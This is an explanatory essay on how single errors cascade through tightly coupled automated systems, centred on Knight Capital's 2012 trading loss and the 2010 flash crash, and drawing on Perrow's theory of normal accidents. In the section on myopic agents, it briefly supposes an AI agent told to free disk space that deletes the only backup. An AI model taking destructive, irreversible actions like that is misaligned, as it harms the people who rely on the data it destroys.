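# How single errors spread through tightly coupled automated systems, and what they show about AI without goals

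## How one error can spread: the terms and the four cases

A single small error can do disproportionate damage when it enters a network of machines that pass it on faster than people can react. Sociologists, engineers and regulators have studied such accidents for decades, mostly one industry at a time. The four cases below come from financial trading, public warning and computer security. Each began with ordinary work, such as a large sale or a routine software update, and became a public failure within about an hour. They are relevant to artificial intelligence because much of the worry about dangerous AI concerns systems that pursue their own goals over long periods, and these accidents happened without such a system.

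| Date | Action | System it entered | Time to halt | Headline harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 6, 2010 (the "flash crash") | An investment firm started an automated program to sell 75,000 stock-index futures | The US futures market and, through it, the share markets | About 13 minutes in the futures, nearly half an hour in individual shares | More than 20,000 trades at prices 60% or more away from those of minutes before |
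| August 1, 2012 (Knight Capital) | A broker began the day's trading with newly installed order-routing software | The US stock exchanges | About 45 minutes | A loss to the broker of more than $460 million |
| January 13, 2018 (Hawaii) | A state employee sent out a missile warning during a drill | The public network that carries alerts to phones, television and radio | 38 minutes | Panic across the state |
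| July 19, 2024 (CrowdStrike) | A security company released an update to software on its customers' computers | Windows computers running that software | 78 minutes | About 8.5 million computers crashed |

The times in the fourth column involve some judgement. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) is the joint inquiry of the two US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote its account at length in *The Flash Crash*. The selling program started at 2:32 p.m., and the futures (contracts whose value follows a share index) stopped falling after an automatic pause at 2:45:28. Individual shares and funds kept trading at absurd prices until about 3:00. The accident therefore lasted about 13 minutes if only the futures are counted, and about 28 minutes if individual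 shares and funds are included.

The Hawaii case also has two possible endpoints. The alert went out at 8:07 a.m., and the Benton Institute's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency* puts the agency's first public denial, on social media, at 8:20. The Congressional Research Service's *Emergency Alerting* puts the correction sent through the same alerting system as the warning at 8:45. The table uses the later time because someone who got the warning by phone and did not follow the agency online could still have been sheltering at 8:44.

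For CrowdStrike, the 78 minutes run from the release of the faulty file at 04:09 UTC to its withdrawal at 05:27, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. Withdrawing the file kept more computers from downloading it but did not repair those that had already crashed. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) says about 99% of the company's Windows installations were back online on July 29, ten days after the release.

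### Coupling and complexity

The American sociologist Charles Perrow gave the best-known account of why small faults grow in some systems. His *Normal Accidents* (1984), which developed from work on the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, compares nuclear power with chemical works, air traffic, shipping, dams and other industries along two dimensions.

One dimension is coupling. In a tightly coupled system, processes cannot be delayed, the steps have to come in a fixed order, there is little slack in supplies or staff, and the only substitutes are those the designers planned. Cars that follow one another a few metres apart on a motorway are tightly coupled. When the first driver brakes hard, the fifth driver's attentiveness hardly helps, because she is too close to the car ahead to react in time. Time is the part of Perrow's idea that matters most for the four cases, so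 *tight coupling* here means a connection between parts with so little slack or delay that a fault in one reaches the next before anyone can step in.

The other dimension is interactive complexity. Parts of a complex system affect each other in ways that nobody planned and that its operators cannot see or cannot immediately understand. Perrow opens his book with an everyday example. Someone with a job interview locks their keys in the apartment after lending the spare to a friend. The neighbour's car is under repair, which leaves the bus or a taxi. The bus drivers are out in a labour dispute, so every taxi is taken. The bus and the taxi had looked like independent back-ups, but the dispute made both unavailable, which a person planning the morning would not have foreseen.

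Perrow thought that people can manage complexity or tight coupling alone. A dam is tightly coupled, but its possible failures are fairly easy to foresee, so engineers can rehearse a response. Universities have many unplanned interactions, but staff usually have time to sort out a problem such as a timetable error. When a system is both complex and tightly coupled, operators can face a problem they do not understand and have no time to work it out. Complex systems also need staff who are free to investigate and improvise, while tightly coupled ones need staff who immediately follow steps worked out in advance, and Perrow did not see how one organisation could train people for both. Extra safety devices help less than one might hope because each adds a part that can interact with the rest. Perrow called the resulting accidents "normal", meaning that the system's structure makes them inevitable,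 even if rare, though critics dispute that they are inevitable.

Perrow thought systems were most dangerous when they were both tightly coupled and complex, and the four cases fit that description to different degrees. The flash crash comes closest. *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010), a statement by a commissioner of the futures regulator, described how traders who exploit price differences carried the shock from one market into others within minutes. The Hawaii system was about as tightly coupled as a system can be, but little in it was hard to understand. An employee sent a message and the network delivered it. Perrow would probably have called this a component failure, his term for an accident in which something breaks and the consequences follow in a foreseeable order. Knight and CrowdStrike fall somewhere between, as each had a defect that nobody had noticed and a fast path from that defect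 to the outside world. Coupling is present in all four cases while the amount of complexity varies, which is a first hint that coupling may matter more to the damage.

### The anatomy of an accident

A *cascade* is a failure in which each affected part causes further parts to fail or act wrongly. The failure can travel along a chain, as it did between markets in 2010. It can also spread from one source to several systems, as in Hawaii, where a single message went to the cell-phone and broadcast alert systems in parallel.

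The *trigger* is the last action before a cascade, without which the cascade would not have started at that moment. CrowdStrike's release of one file on July 19, 2024 was a trigger. Calling an action the trigger leaves open whether some other event would have set off the same cascade a day later. People can also disagree about which action was the trigger. In a speech about the 2010 inquiry, an SEC official noted that the firm had sold half of its 75,000 contracts after 2:45, when the futures were already recovering. The official argued that it would have been premature to give that sale the leading role based on price and volume figures alone.

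Often the trigger is harmless in itself and does damage by activating a *latent fault*, a defect already in the system that has no effect until something triggers it. Knight Capital, for example, stopped using a piece of its trading code in 2003, but the code was still present and able to run in August 2012, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Normal operation is weak evidence that a system has no latent faults. CrowdStrike had sent out several earlier updates of the same kind without trouble while the defect was on its customers' machines.

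An *access point* is the place in a system from which someone or something acts, together with the permissions and connections that belong to it. The Hawaii employee worked at a terminal with authority to put a warning on phones and broadcasts throughout the state. If he had held the same mistaken belief but had only a desk telephone, he would have alarmed a few colleagues, and one of them would presumably have corrected him. The concept is useful for distinguishing an actor's own traits from the access its position provides.

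The *blast radius* of a faulty action is how much of a system, or how many people, it can affect before someone contains it. The CrowdStrike error affected only Windows computers. CrowdStrike's *Technical Details on Today's Outage* lists computers running Linux or macOS, which do not use the file in question, as unaffected. Cybersecurity Dive reported Microsoft's estimate that 8.5 million devices were affected, less than 1% of all Windows machines. That small share can mislead, since hospitals and airlines were among the organisations with affected machines, as TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* noted. A count of machines is therefore only a rough measure of blast radius, and a count of the people who depended on them would be better if it were available.

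*Time to halt* is the time from the faulty action until it stops causing new harm. At Knight it was about 45 minutes, during which the firm's technicians looked for the cause while the system kept sending orders to the market. Time to halt does not include repair, which can take much longer and took ten days at CrowdStrike. Delay can also cause further harm. In *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, McGinnis (2018) testified for the federal communications regulator that the late correction had made the panic worse.

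Four further terms describe ways to keep either the blast radius or the time to halt small.

- A *hard limit* is an automatic control that refuses an action above a set size, whatever the operator wants. Knight had something that resembled one. It had assigned a limit of $2 million to the account in which the unwanted shares piled up, but had not connected that figure to anything that could stop an order.
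- A *circuit breaker* is an automatic rule that pauses a market or service when activity crosses a threshold. The pause in the futures market in 2010 lasted five seconds.
- A *staged release* sends a change to a small group first and widens it only if no fault appears. CrowdStrike introduced this for the type of file involved after the accident.
- A *rollback* returns a system to its earlier version or state. CrowdStrike's withdrawal of the file was one, and it worked only for machines that had not yet crashed.

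### Acting without a goal

A *goal-less action* is one that no person or system chose for any outcome beyond the step itself. When Knight's router sent out another order, it was carrying out an instruction, and no part of it evaluated how the order would affect the share price or the firm. The term describes only the action, so a person with plans for life can still perform a goal-less action, such as clicking "OK" out of habit.

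A *myopic agent* is an AI system that optimizes only its current step or episode and gives no weight to what comes after. An episode is a run of steps with a definite end, such as one game or one assigned task. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from numerical rewards, has a standard way of writing this down. An agent at step *t* tries to make the following sum as large as it can, on average:

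r(t) + γ·r(t+1) + γ²·r(t+2) + …

Here r(t) is the reward at step *t*, and γ (gamma), the discount factor, is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much future rewards count. With γ at 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% of its full value. With γ at 0, only the first reward counts, and the agent is myopic in the strictest sense. An agent that is myopic over an episode may give full weight to every reward up to the last step and none to anything later. The definition concerns what the finished system optimizes, so a developer can train a system with γ at 0 and still not know for certain that it optimizes only the immediate reward.

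Discussions of AI risk often confuse three conditions: having no goal, having a goal that ends with the present step, and having a long-term goal. One way to tell them apart is to imagine giving the system reliable information about the consequences of what it is about to do. The information makes no difference to a system without a goal, so Knight's router would have sent its orders anyway. A strictly myopic agent, whose goal ends with the present step, will change its action if the information concerns that step and ignore it if it concerns next week. A system with a long-term goal will take next week into account and may accept a loss now for a better result later.

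The selling program of 2010 almost fits the middle category, the myopic agent. Its operators had set it to sell at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. It was not a myopic agent, because it followed a fixed rule and optimized nothing, but its target was similarly short-term. The firm behind it had a longer-term aim. It wanted a hedge, or protection for shares it already owned against a fall in the market.

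Some AI safety researchers favour myopic systems, arguing that a system indifferent to the future has no reason to scheme for it. Removing that motive doesn't limit how much damage a system with powerful access can do in one step. A myopic agent told to free disk space might delete the only backup, because the backup won't be needed until after its episode has ended.

None of the people or companies behind the four triggers wanted the outcome. Knight bore most of the harm from its own error. CrowdStrike meant its file to detect a new kind of attack. The US Federal Communications Commission concluded that the employee in Hawaii believed the missile threat was real, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC’s final report on false missile alert cites human error*. The 2010 case needs a qualification, because in 2015 US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with manipulating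 the same futures market on several days, including May 6. He pleaded guilty in 2016 to fraud and spoofing (placing orders with the intention of cancelling them), but he wanted trading profits and did not plan a market-wide crash.

Someone can cause an outcome they didn't want and still have had a goal. The Hawaii employee urgently wanted to get people into shelter, and he acted competently given what he believed. The investment firm and CrowdStrike's engineers had purposes too. Strictly goal-less actions occurred mainly inside the machines, after a person with an ordinary purpose had started them. The cases are therefore good evidence about harm without malice, but weaker evidence about harm from an actor that wants nothing, the condition closest to the AI systems at issue.

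Each case can therefore be explained in two ways. The damage may have resulted from the system's speed, reach and missing limits, in which case almost any actor at that access point could have caused it. Or something about the actor may have mattered, such as what it believed, how long it kept going, or whether it adjusted when things went wrong. The question in each case is which features of the system and the actor determined how bad the event became.

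## Knight Capital, 2012: orders sent without a stopping rule

Knight Capital was a market maker, a firm that stands ready to buy shares from sellers and sell shares to buyers. In 2011 and 2012 it took part in about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On the morning of August 1, 2012, one of its programs kept trading for about 45 minutes to fill customers' orders that it had already filled, because the instruction that should have stopped it no longer worked.

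Most of what is known about events inside Knight comes from the SEC's order of October 2013, which settled the regulator's case without the firm admitting or denying the findings. Kitchen Soap's *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013), a critique from the field of web engineering, objects to reading the order as an explanation of the accident. A regulator has to show where a firm broke the rules, not find out why its staff acted as they did. The United States has an independent board that investigates aviation crashes, but it had nothing similar for electronic trading. The order is therefore a good source for what the software did and which safeguards Knight lacked, but a poor one for what people at the firm knew and thought.

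### Parent and child orders

A broker that wants 1,000 shares for a customer may not find them all in one place. Knight's system treated such a request as a *parent order*. Its router, SMARS, automatically split the parent into smaller *child orders* and sent them to different exchanges at high speed. If one exchange had 300 shares on offer and another had 700, two child orders could fill the parent. SMARS accounted for roughly 1% or more of all trading in US-listed shares.

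When software splits a parent order into child orders, they fill at different times, and some may not fill at all. So the software has to keep a running total of the shares traded and stop when that total reaches the size of the parent order. One old piece of code in SMARS no longer kept this total.

### Seven years of a latent fault

The old code was a function named Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. In 2005 Knight's engineers moved Power Peg's share counter to an earlier point in the SMARS code so they could use it for another application, and they did not retest Power Peg. After that change, Power Peg would no longer have stopped once an order was filled, but the defect had no effect for seven years because nobody was running it.

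In 2012 the New York Stock Exchange prepared its Retail Liquidity Program, a new system for trading the orders of individual investors. The exchange meant it partly to take business from Knight, according to Fortune's *Why Knight lost $440 million in 45 minutes* (2012). Knight's customers wanted to take part, so the firm wrote new code for SMARS. It had little time, because the program had received approval only a month before it opened on August 1, according to Gandel's *In Knight Capital fiasco, a flurry of rule changes* (2012).

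Knight's engineers reused an old flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, so that SMARS could recognise orders meant for the new program. The flag had once switched on Power Peg. The engineers planned to delete Power Peg at the same time, so that "yes" would lead to the new code. This was safe only if the change reached every server, because the flag would still start Power Peg on any server that had the old code.

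Starting July 27, Knight installed the new code on a few of its eight servers at a time over successive days, but a technician did not copy it to the eighth. No second technician checked the work, no written procedure required a check, and nobody noticed the omission. Staging the release this way probably gave little protection, because the exchange's program had not opened yet. Few if any orders would have carried the flag, so a server without the new code would have behaved like the others.

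The SEC concluded that a simple double-check could have found the missed server and prevented the accident. This is hard to dispute as a statement about the mechanics, but Kitchen Soap cautions against such statements because they describe what would have prevented an accident without explaining why the people involved did something else. Firms also skip procedural steps on ordinary days, usually without harm, and the omission might look much less reckless if Knight had lost $1,000. The tight schedule makes time pressure a plausible explanation for the missed server, but the SEC's findings don't establish it.

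### Why the loop never ended

The code below makes the fault easier to see. It is a simplified reconstruction of Knight's program, based on the SEC's description.

```
# Power Peg while Knight still used it
filled = 0
while filled < parent_order.size:
    executed = send_child_order()
    filled = filled + executed

# Power Peg after the counter moved in 2005
filled = 0
while filled < parent_order.size:
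    send_child_order()
```

Suppose the parent order is for 500 shares and each child order buys 100. The first version sends five child orders, `filled` reaches 500, and the loop ends. In the second version, nothing updates `filled`, so it stays at 0 and the loop keeps sending orders until someone shuts it off. Another part of Knight's system registered that the parent orders were complete, but it had no way to pass this on to SMARS.

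The market opened at 9:30 a.m. Seven servers processed the flagged orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg. In about 45 minutes, 212 parent orders led to more than 4 million executions, or completed trades, in 154 stocks, for a total of more than 397 million shares. That is about 18,900 executions for each parent order, and about 1,480 every second. (The press release from the SEC (2013) gives the 4 million as orders sent. The order itself counts executions and puts the number of orders only at "millions".)

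The average execution was for only about 100 shares. A limit on order size would probably have let nearly all the orders through, because the error was in how many were sent.

When the orders stopped, Knight had a net long position of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks, which were shares it owned and did not want. It also had a net short position of about $3.15 billion in 74 others, which were shares it had sold without owning and would have to buy back. Closing these positions produced the loss. According to The New York Times' *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million* (2012), Knight's own buying had pushed many prices up, and the firm then had to sell the shares for less. Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced reported that week that Goldman Sachs had agreed to take over the accumulated shares at a discount.

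The day after the accident, Knight Capital Group (2012) put the loss at about $440 million. In October it reported the loss as $461.1 million (Wagner, 2012, *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss*), which is consistent with the SEC's figure of more than $460 million. The morning's loss exceeded the firm's combined pre-tax earnings for the previous two years, which its 2012 annual report (Knight Capital Group, *Form 10-K*) lists as $150 million for 2010 and $187 million for 2011.

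### Why nobody stopped it

Knight had warnings before the market opened. Some customers had sent pre-market orders for the new program, and these also reached SMARS. From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system responded to them by sending e-mails that named the router and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". A group of employees received 97 of these e-mails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and the staff did not usually review them. Nobody acted on them before the open or used them to diagnose the problem afterwards, although they named the faulty code.

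Knight checked orders too early to catch this error. Its checks were in the customer interface and the order-management system, which handled orders before they reached SMARS. The 212 parent orders passed because they were genuine. The error arose later, when the router turned each one into thousands of child orders, and Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it. Knight did limit the gap between an order's limit price and the best price in the market to 9.5%, but this limit did not apply to orders that arrived before the open for the opening auction, as these 212 had.

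The unwanted shares accumulated in Knight's 33 Account, which held trades that the system could not match to an unfilled order. Senior staff saw the position growing when the market opened. To monitor positions, they relied mainly on PMON, a program that displayed them after the trades had taken place. PMON sent no automatic warnings and did not show each account's limit, so staff had to know the limit to see that Knight had exceeded it. In heavy trading, it also lagged and gave inaccurate figures. Because the 33 Account collected positions from several sources, staff could not quickly tell where the unwanted shares had come from.

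An automatic stop at the account's $2 million limit would probably have acted within the first minute. Knight ended with long and short positions totaling $6.65 billion, or almost $2.5 million a second if they had grown steadily over the 45 minutes. At that pace the account would have passed its limit within the first second, though the real pace was slower at the start. Knight knew how to build such a control, since it automatically shut down trading in certain strategies of one trading group when profits or losses passed a set limit.

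The SEC also examined why Knight had not found these gaps earlier. The agency's market access rule, adopted in 2010, already required brokers to have controls against erroneous orders, and Knight had reviewed its systems before the rule took effect in July 2011. The reviewers mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. They did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. Later reviews also left this question out, even after an unrelated trading error cost the firm nearly $7.5 million in October 2011.

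Knight learned of the problem quickly but was slow to stop the orders. The New York Stock Exchange contacted Knight within minutes of the open, according to the exchange's chief executive, and some Knight employees sent alarmed messages to managers, as Silver-Greenberg and colleagues reported. Traders at other firms were baffled that the orders went on for so long, since they were used to having a kill switch, a command that halts all trading at once. One said that even a minute or two would have surprised him.

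Knight had no rule for disconnecting the system. An employee would have had to decide, without guidance, to cut off a system that customers depended on before anyone knew what was wrong. The technology team understandably looked for the cause first, but Knight lost more than $10 million a minute while they searched.

### The rollback that spread the fault

One attempt at a repair made the accident worse. Knight removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly.

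The decision was wrong, because the trouble came from the one server that didn't have the new software. But it was not foolish. Trading had gone wrong on the first day the software was used, so it was the obvious suspect, and going back to the previous version is a standard response. This fits the general principle, described in Kitchen Soap, that people do what makes sense to them given their goals and what they can see of the situation.

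A rollback helps if the earlier version is sound and still compatible with the rest of the system. Neither condition held at Knight. The earlier version contained Power Peg without its counter, and customers' orders were still arriving with the flag set to "yes". The new code had responded to that flag by running the right function. Once the new code was removed, the flag started Power Peg on those servers too, so the fault on one machine could now occur on all eight.

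It is unclear how much this added to the loss, because the SEC did not say when the removal happened or break the executions down by server. Trading volume offers a rough hint. Silver-Greenberg and colleagues reported that volume on the New York Stock Exchange was 12% above its recent average in the first minute and 116% above it in the third. It peaked at 9:58, at about six times the usual level, and was nearly back to normal by 10:15. Almost half an hour of growth would fit a repair that spread the fault, but it would also fit a single server working through more and more unfinished loops, since every new flagged order started another one.

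Disconnecting SMARS would have stopped the orders whatever the cause. Refusing orders for the new program would probably have stopped them too, because nothing would have called Power Peg without the flag those orders carried. The rollback was riskier because it depended on a correct diagnosis.

### Prices, and the trades that stood

Knight's orders moved the market in many of the 154 stocks. In 75 of them, the firm accounted for more than 20% of trading and contributed to price moves of more than 5%. In 37 of those 75, it accounted for more than half of trading, and prices moved by more than 10%. Shares in Wizzard Software, which had closed at $3.50 the night before, rose above $14. Even shares in a company as large as Berkshire Hathaway traded more in the first hour than in a typical full day, according to IEEE Spectrum's *“Technology Issue” Roils Stock Market*.

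The disturbance stayed mostly within the stocks Knight was trading. The S&P 500, an index of large US companies, ended the day down only 0.3%, according to Arab News' *Error by Knight Capital rips through US stock market*. New circuit breakers paused trading in some of the stocks with the largest swings. Mary Schapiro, who chaired the SEC, said in a statement quoted in CMS's *SEC* (2012) that they had limited the damage. Because of Knight's orders, some other traders got worse prices and some got better ones.

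The exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks, and only those at prices at least 30% above or below the opening price. The threshold came from rules that the SEC (2010) had approved after the flash crash. Where no single-stock circuit breaker applied and an error involved between five and 20 stocks, exchanges cancelled trades at least 10% away from a reference price, usually the last price before the disruption. If more than 20 stocks were involved, the threshold rose to 30%. Knight's error involved far more than 20 stocks, so the higher threshold applied and most of its trades stood.

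Knight asked the SEC for an exemption over the following weekend. The SEC refused, as the Lincoln Daily News (2012) reported, and Knight's chief executive, Tom Joyce, said he would have liked more flexibility for what was plainly a mistake. Schapiro later defended the refusal and, according to Financial Planning's *Schapiro*, saw no good reason to "socialize the losses" from one firm's technology across the market. Her argument has force, since Knight's counterparties had done nothing wrong and canceling the trades would have taken away prices they had accepted in good faith. But the refusal also meant that Knight could not undo the losses a software error had caused within 45 minutes.

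### Rescue and loss of independence

Knight's shares fell 32% on the day of the accident and another 63% the next day, to $2.58, losing three quarters of their value in two days. Several brokers stopped sending it orders. On August 2, Knight Capital Group announced that its brokerage subsidiaries still fully met their capital requirements, but the SEC later found that the accident had caused significant capital problems. The firm's auditors wrote that the loss raised "substantial doubt" about its ability to stay in business, according to a Knight filing.

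Knight was in danger because it had lost the confidence of others as well as money. It depended on short-term funding that lenders could withdraw from one day to the next. In a notice about the rescue, Knight Capital Group (2012) explained that the loss had driven away customers and trading partners and caused a liquidity crisis, or shortage of ready cash. This part of the accident depended on people's decisions, so it took days, which left the firm a weekend to negotiate.

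On August 6, Knight Capital Group (2012) announced that six investors had put in $400 million. The investment bank Jefferies had designed the deal and invested alongside the private-equity firm Blackstone, the trading firm Getco, and the financial companies Stephens, Stifel and TD Ameritrade. The investors received preferred shares that paid 2% and could be converted into ordinary shares at $1.50 each. Full conversion would add about 267 million shares to the roughly 98 million outstanding, giving the investors about 73% of the company. The exchange's rules would normally have required a shareholder vote, but Knight used an exception for firms in financial distress, on the grounds that waiting for a vote would seriously endanger its survival.

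The $400 million kept Knight in business, but the firm stayed independent for less than a year. Its revenue fell from $1.4 billion in 2011 to $736 million in 2012, when it lost $537 million before tax. On December 19 it announced a merger with Getco, one of its rescuers, and the two firms combined under a new parent company on July 1, 2013 (KCG Holdings, *Knight Capital Group And GETCO Complete Merger*, 2013). Knight's shareholders could exchange each share for $3.75 in cash or a third of a share in the new company. According to preliminary results in Mondo Visione (2013), the owners of about 270 million shares chose cash and the owners of fewer than 7 million chose stock.

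The people who owned Knight shares before the accident bore the cost. Judging from the two days of losses, each share had been worth about $10, so a shareholder who held on and took the cash got a little over a third of that. An investor who had converted at $1.50 and took the same cash got two and a half times the purchase price.

Three months after the merger, the SEC fined the firm $12 million, less than 3% of what the accident had cost. The settlement also required the firm to hire an independent consultant to review its software development and risk controls. The trading firm Virtu bought KCG in July 2017 for $20 a share, as Markets Media (2017) reported.

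## The 2010 flash crash: trading programs reacting to each other

Unlike Knight's router, which kept trading because of a defect, the program that sold 75,000 futures contracts on May 6, 2010 had no known defect and followed its operators' instructions. The damage came from how it and other working programs reacted to one another in a market running short of buyers.

### The market before the sale

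The contracts were E-minis, futures on the S&P 500 share index that trade only electronically, on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). One contract is worth $50 times the index, which came to a little over $50,000 that week. When a contract expires, the two sides settle the difference in cash instead of delivering shares. Investors use E-minis to bet on the whole US share market or to protect themselves against a fall in it. E-mini prices usually move slightly before share prices.

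An *order book* lists the offers to buy and sell that are waiting at each price. Suppose the best offers to buy are for 300 contracts at 1,100.00 and another 500 at 1,099.75. Someone who sells 200 contracts gets 1,100.00 for all of them, but someone who sells 1,000 uses up both offers and has to accept lower prices for the last 200. The quantity waiting in the book is its *depth*, and when there is little depth, a small sale moves the price a long way. *Liquidity* is the ability to buy or sell without moving the price much.

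Much of the depth comes from intermediaries, who buy from one investor and sell to another soon afterwards. Some are market makers like Knight. Others are high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell very large numbers of contracts and hold each one briefly. Share exchanges require some market makers to keep quoting prices, but Kirilenko and colleagues note that the E-mini market did not. They also found that all the intermediaries together never held more than 6,000 contracts on balance over the four days they studied, including May 6. These firms could resell contracts quickly, but together they could hold less than a tenth of what the program was about to sell.

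Investors were already worried about Greek debt that afternoon, and the Dow Jones index of large US companies had fallen about 2.5% by 2:30 p.m. According to the executive summary of the joint CFTC and SEC staff report, reprinted in the blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010), buy-side depth in the E-mini order book fell from nearly $6 billion early in the morning to $2.65 billion by 2:30.

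### An order to sell at 9% of volume

Regulators did not name the seller in their report, but officials identified it to The New York Times as Waddell & Reed, a mutual fund company in Kansas. The company said it sold because it feared the European crisis would spread to the United States. The sale, worth about $4.1 billion, protected part of a $75 billion portfolio. Barclays Capital supplied the selling program, and Waddell & Reed chose its settings.

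Under the 9% rule, if traders had exchanged 20,000 contracts in the last minute, the program's sales target for the next minute would be 1,800. The program had no minimum price and no minimum period over which to spread the sale.

A rule based on volume is a reasonable way to sell a large position on most days, because a large seller attracts less notice and usually finds more buyers when many people are trading. CME Group, the exchange's owner, defended the order as legitimate and consistent with market practice, and described the 9% target as a way of adapting to liquidity. The regulators' staff objected that high volume is a poor sign of liquidity in a volatile market, because the same few contracts can change hands many times without any long-term buyer appearing.

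The same firm had made a sale at least this large within the previous 12 months. That time it combined manual orders with several programs that used price and time as well as volume, and it took more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts. On May 6 the whole sale took about 20 minutes. This suggests that the program's settings mattered at least as much as the size of the sale, although the market was also under more stress on May 6.

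### How resales sped up the selling

High-frequency traders and other intermediaries probably bought the first contracts the program sold. They did not want to keep the contracts, so they resold them, often to each other. Each resale added to the market's trading volume. The program responded to the higher volume by selling faster, which left the intermediaries with more contracts to resell.

A toy model shows how strong this feedback could be. It is a simplification and leaves out prices altogether:

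S(next) = 0.09 × (V + (1 + k) × S)

S is the number of contracts the program sells in a minute, and S(next) is the number it sells in the following minute. V is the background volume, the trading that would have taken place anyway. k is the number of times intermediaries resell each contract they buy from the program. S is multiplied by 1 + k because each contract adds one unit of volume when the program sells it and k more when intermediaries resell it.

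With k = 4, the rule becomes S(next) = 0.09V + 0.45S. The selling rate settles where S(next) equals S:

S = 0.09V + 0.45S
0.55S = 0.09V
S ≈ 0.164V

Without resales, the same calculation gives about 0.099V. Four resales per contract therefore make the program sell about 65% faster, although no new investor has entered the market and nobody has changed the program's settings.

The selling rate settles only if each extra contract sold leads to less than one extra contract sold in the next minute. This multiplier is 0.09 × (1 + k), which reaches 1 when k = 1/0.09 − 1, or about 10.1. If k is higher, sales in the model grow without limit. The table assumes a background volume of 20,000 contracts a minute, a round number chosen only for illustration.

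| Resales per contract (k) | Multiplier | Sales in minute 5 | Sales in minute 10 | Level at which sales settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 | 1,978 | 1,978 | 1,978 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 3,212 | 3,272 | 3,273 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 7,371 | 11,724 | 18,000 |
| 15 | 1.44 | 21,239 | 152,745 | none |

The real program had only 75,000 contracts to sell, so its sales could not grow forever. At the rate in the last row of the table, it would have finished within six minutes. But after 13 minutes it had sold only about 35,000 contracts, an average of roughly 2,700 a minute, so its sales cannot have grown that fast for long. The true k is unknown and must have changed from minute to minute. The model shows why the selling could speed up, but it does not prove that this feedback caused most of the fall in price.

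### Thirteen minutes down and five seconds of rest

For about nine minutes the market absorbed the sale without a sudden drop. High-frequency traders built up a net holding of about 3,300 contracts, close to the most they usually kept, and then began to sell.

| Time (Eastern) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | The program starts selling |
| 2:41–2:44 | High-frequency traders sell about 2,000 of the contracts they hold, and the E-mini falls about 3% |
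| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | They trade more than 27,000 contracts and end up with only about 200 more than before, while the price drops another 1.7% |
| 2:45:28 | The E-mini reaches its low of 1,056 and the exchange pauses trading |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes |
| 2:47:54 | Shares in the consulting firm Accenture trade at one cent |
| About 2:51 | The program finishes |
| About 3:00 | Most shares are back at normal prices |

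Volume had stopped measuring demand, most clearly in the 14 seconds before the pause. The regulators' staff called the rapid passing of contracts back and forth a "hot potato" effect. The 27,000 contracts traded in those seconds could have raised the program's target for the following minute by up to about 2,400, although almost nobody had taken on a lasting position. Meanwhile, buy orders in the book had shrunk to about $58 million, less than 1% of that morning's level.

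The E-mini fell 5.1% between 2:32 and the low, according to Kirilenko and colleagues, and nearly all of that came after 2:41. Craig Donohue, CME's chief executive, described the final moments of the fall to regulators in *Statement of Craig S. Donohue* (2010). The E-mini lost 12.75 points in about half a second on the sale of 1,100 contracts. The last six points went in five thousandths of a second, when stop orders for about 400 contracts executed. A stop order is an instruction to sell once the price falls to a chosen level, so a group of them can set off a small cascade, with each sale lowering the price enough to trigger the next.

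CME's circuit breaker, called Stop Logic, halted trading when stop orders would otherwise have pushed the E-mini's price more than six points. For five seconds traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trade could take place. The exchange then held a short auction to set the reopening price. Trading resumed at 1,056.75, slightly above the low, and the price rose more than 40 points in the next three minutes.

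The circuit breakers that covered the whole share market did not trigger. At that time of day they required a 20% fall in the Dow, which was down just under 10% at its lowest point. A sharp movement in a single contract triggered the pause that did take effect, without anyone having to decide that there was an emergency.

The pause may not have caused the recovery, although the timing suggests it did. In *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction* (2016), Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin found that reports of trades in SPY, a large fund that follows the S&P 500, reached the public record with growing delays as the crash developed. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the reports began to be labelled as late, and the recovery started immediately afterwards. Traders may have withdrawn because they could not trust the prices on their screens, then returned once the labels explained the discrepancy.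 The late reports may equally have been a symptom of frantic trading. The researchers called their evidence preliminary and did not rule out that the pause was necessary for the labels to be corrected.

### From one contract to thousands of shares

The fall moved from futures to shares through arbitrage, which is trading on price differences. An E-mini and the 500 shares behind the index should have nearly the same value. When the E-mini became cheaper, arbitrage firms bought it and sold SPY or the individual shares. These trades supported the futures price a little and lowered share prices. By 2:45 SPY had fallen more than 6%.

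Buyers then also became scarce in individual shares, just as the futures were about to recover. Many firms that normally quoted prices had programs that stopped trading automatically after a large move, so that staff could check whether something was wrong. This rule was sensible for each firm, but when they all applied it within the same minute, the market lost the buyers it needed. Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters* describes a similar effect in the futures market, where firms with similar algorithms reacted in the same way and pushed prices in the same direction.

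Staff at these firms had to decide whether to resume trading. They told regulators they had worried about faulty data, their own losses and a possible catastrophe they had not yet heard about. Some resumed trading by hand, but with volume at nearly ten times its usual level, they could follow only a few shares at a time. Brokers that normally filled small investors' orders themselves sent most of those orders to the exchanges, adding to the selling there.

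The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in shares that fell sharply, but other exchanges did not have to follow. It slowed trading in Procter & Gamble at 2:45:52, and the shares reached their low of $39.37 more than a minute later. Accenture fell to one cent 104 seconds after the exchange had slowed trading in it. Donohue thought that orders had simply moved to venues with fewer buyers, so the safeguard may have diverted sales to the places least able to absorb them.

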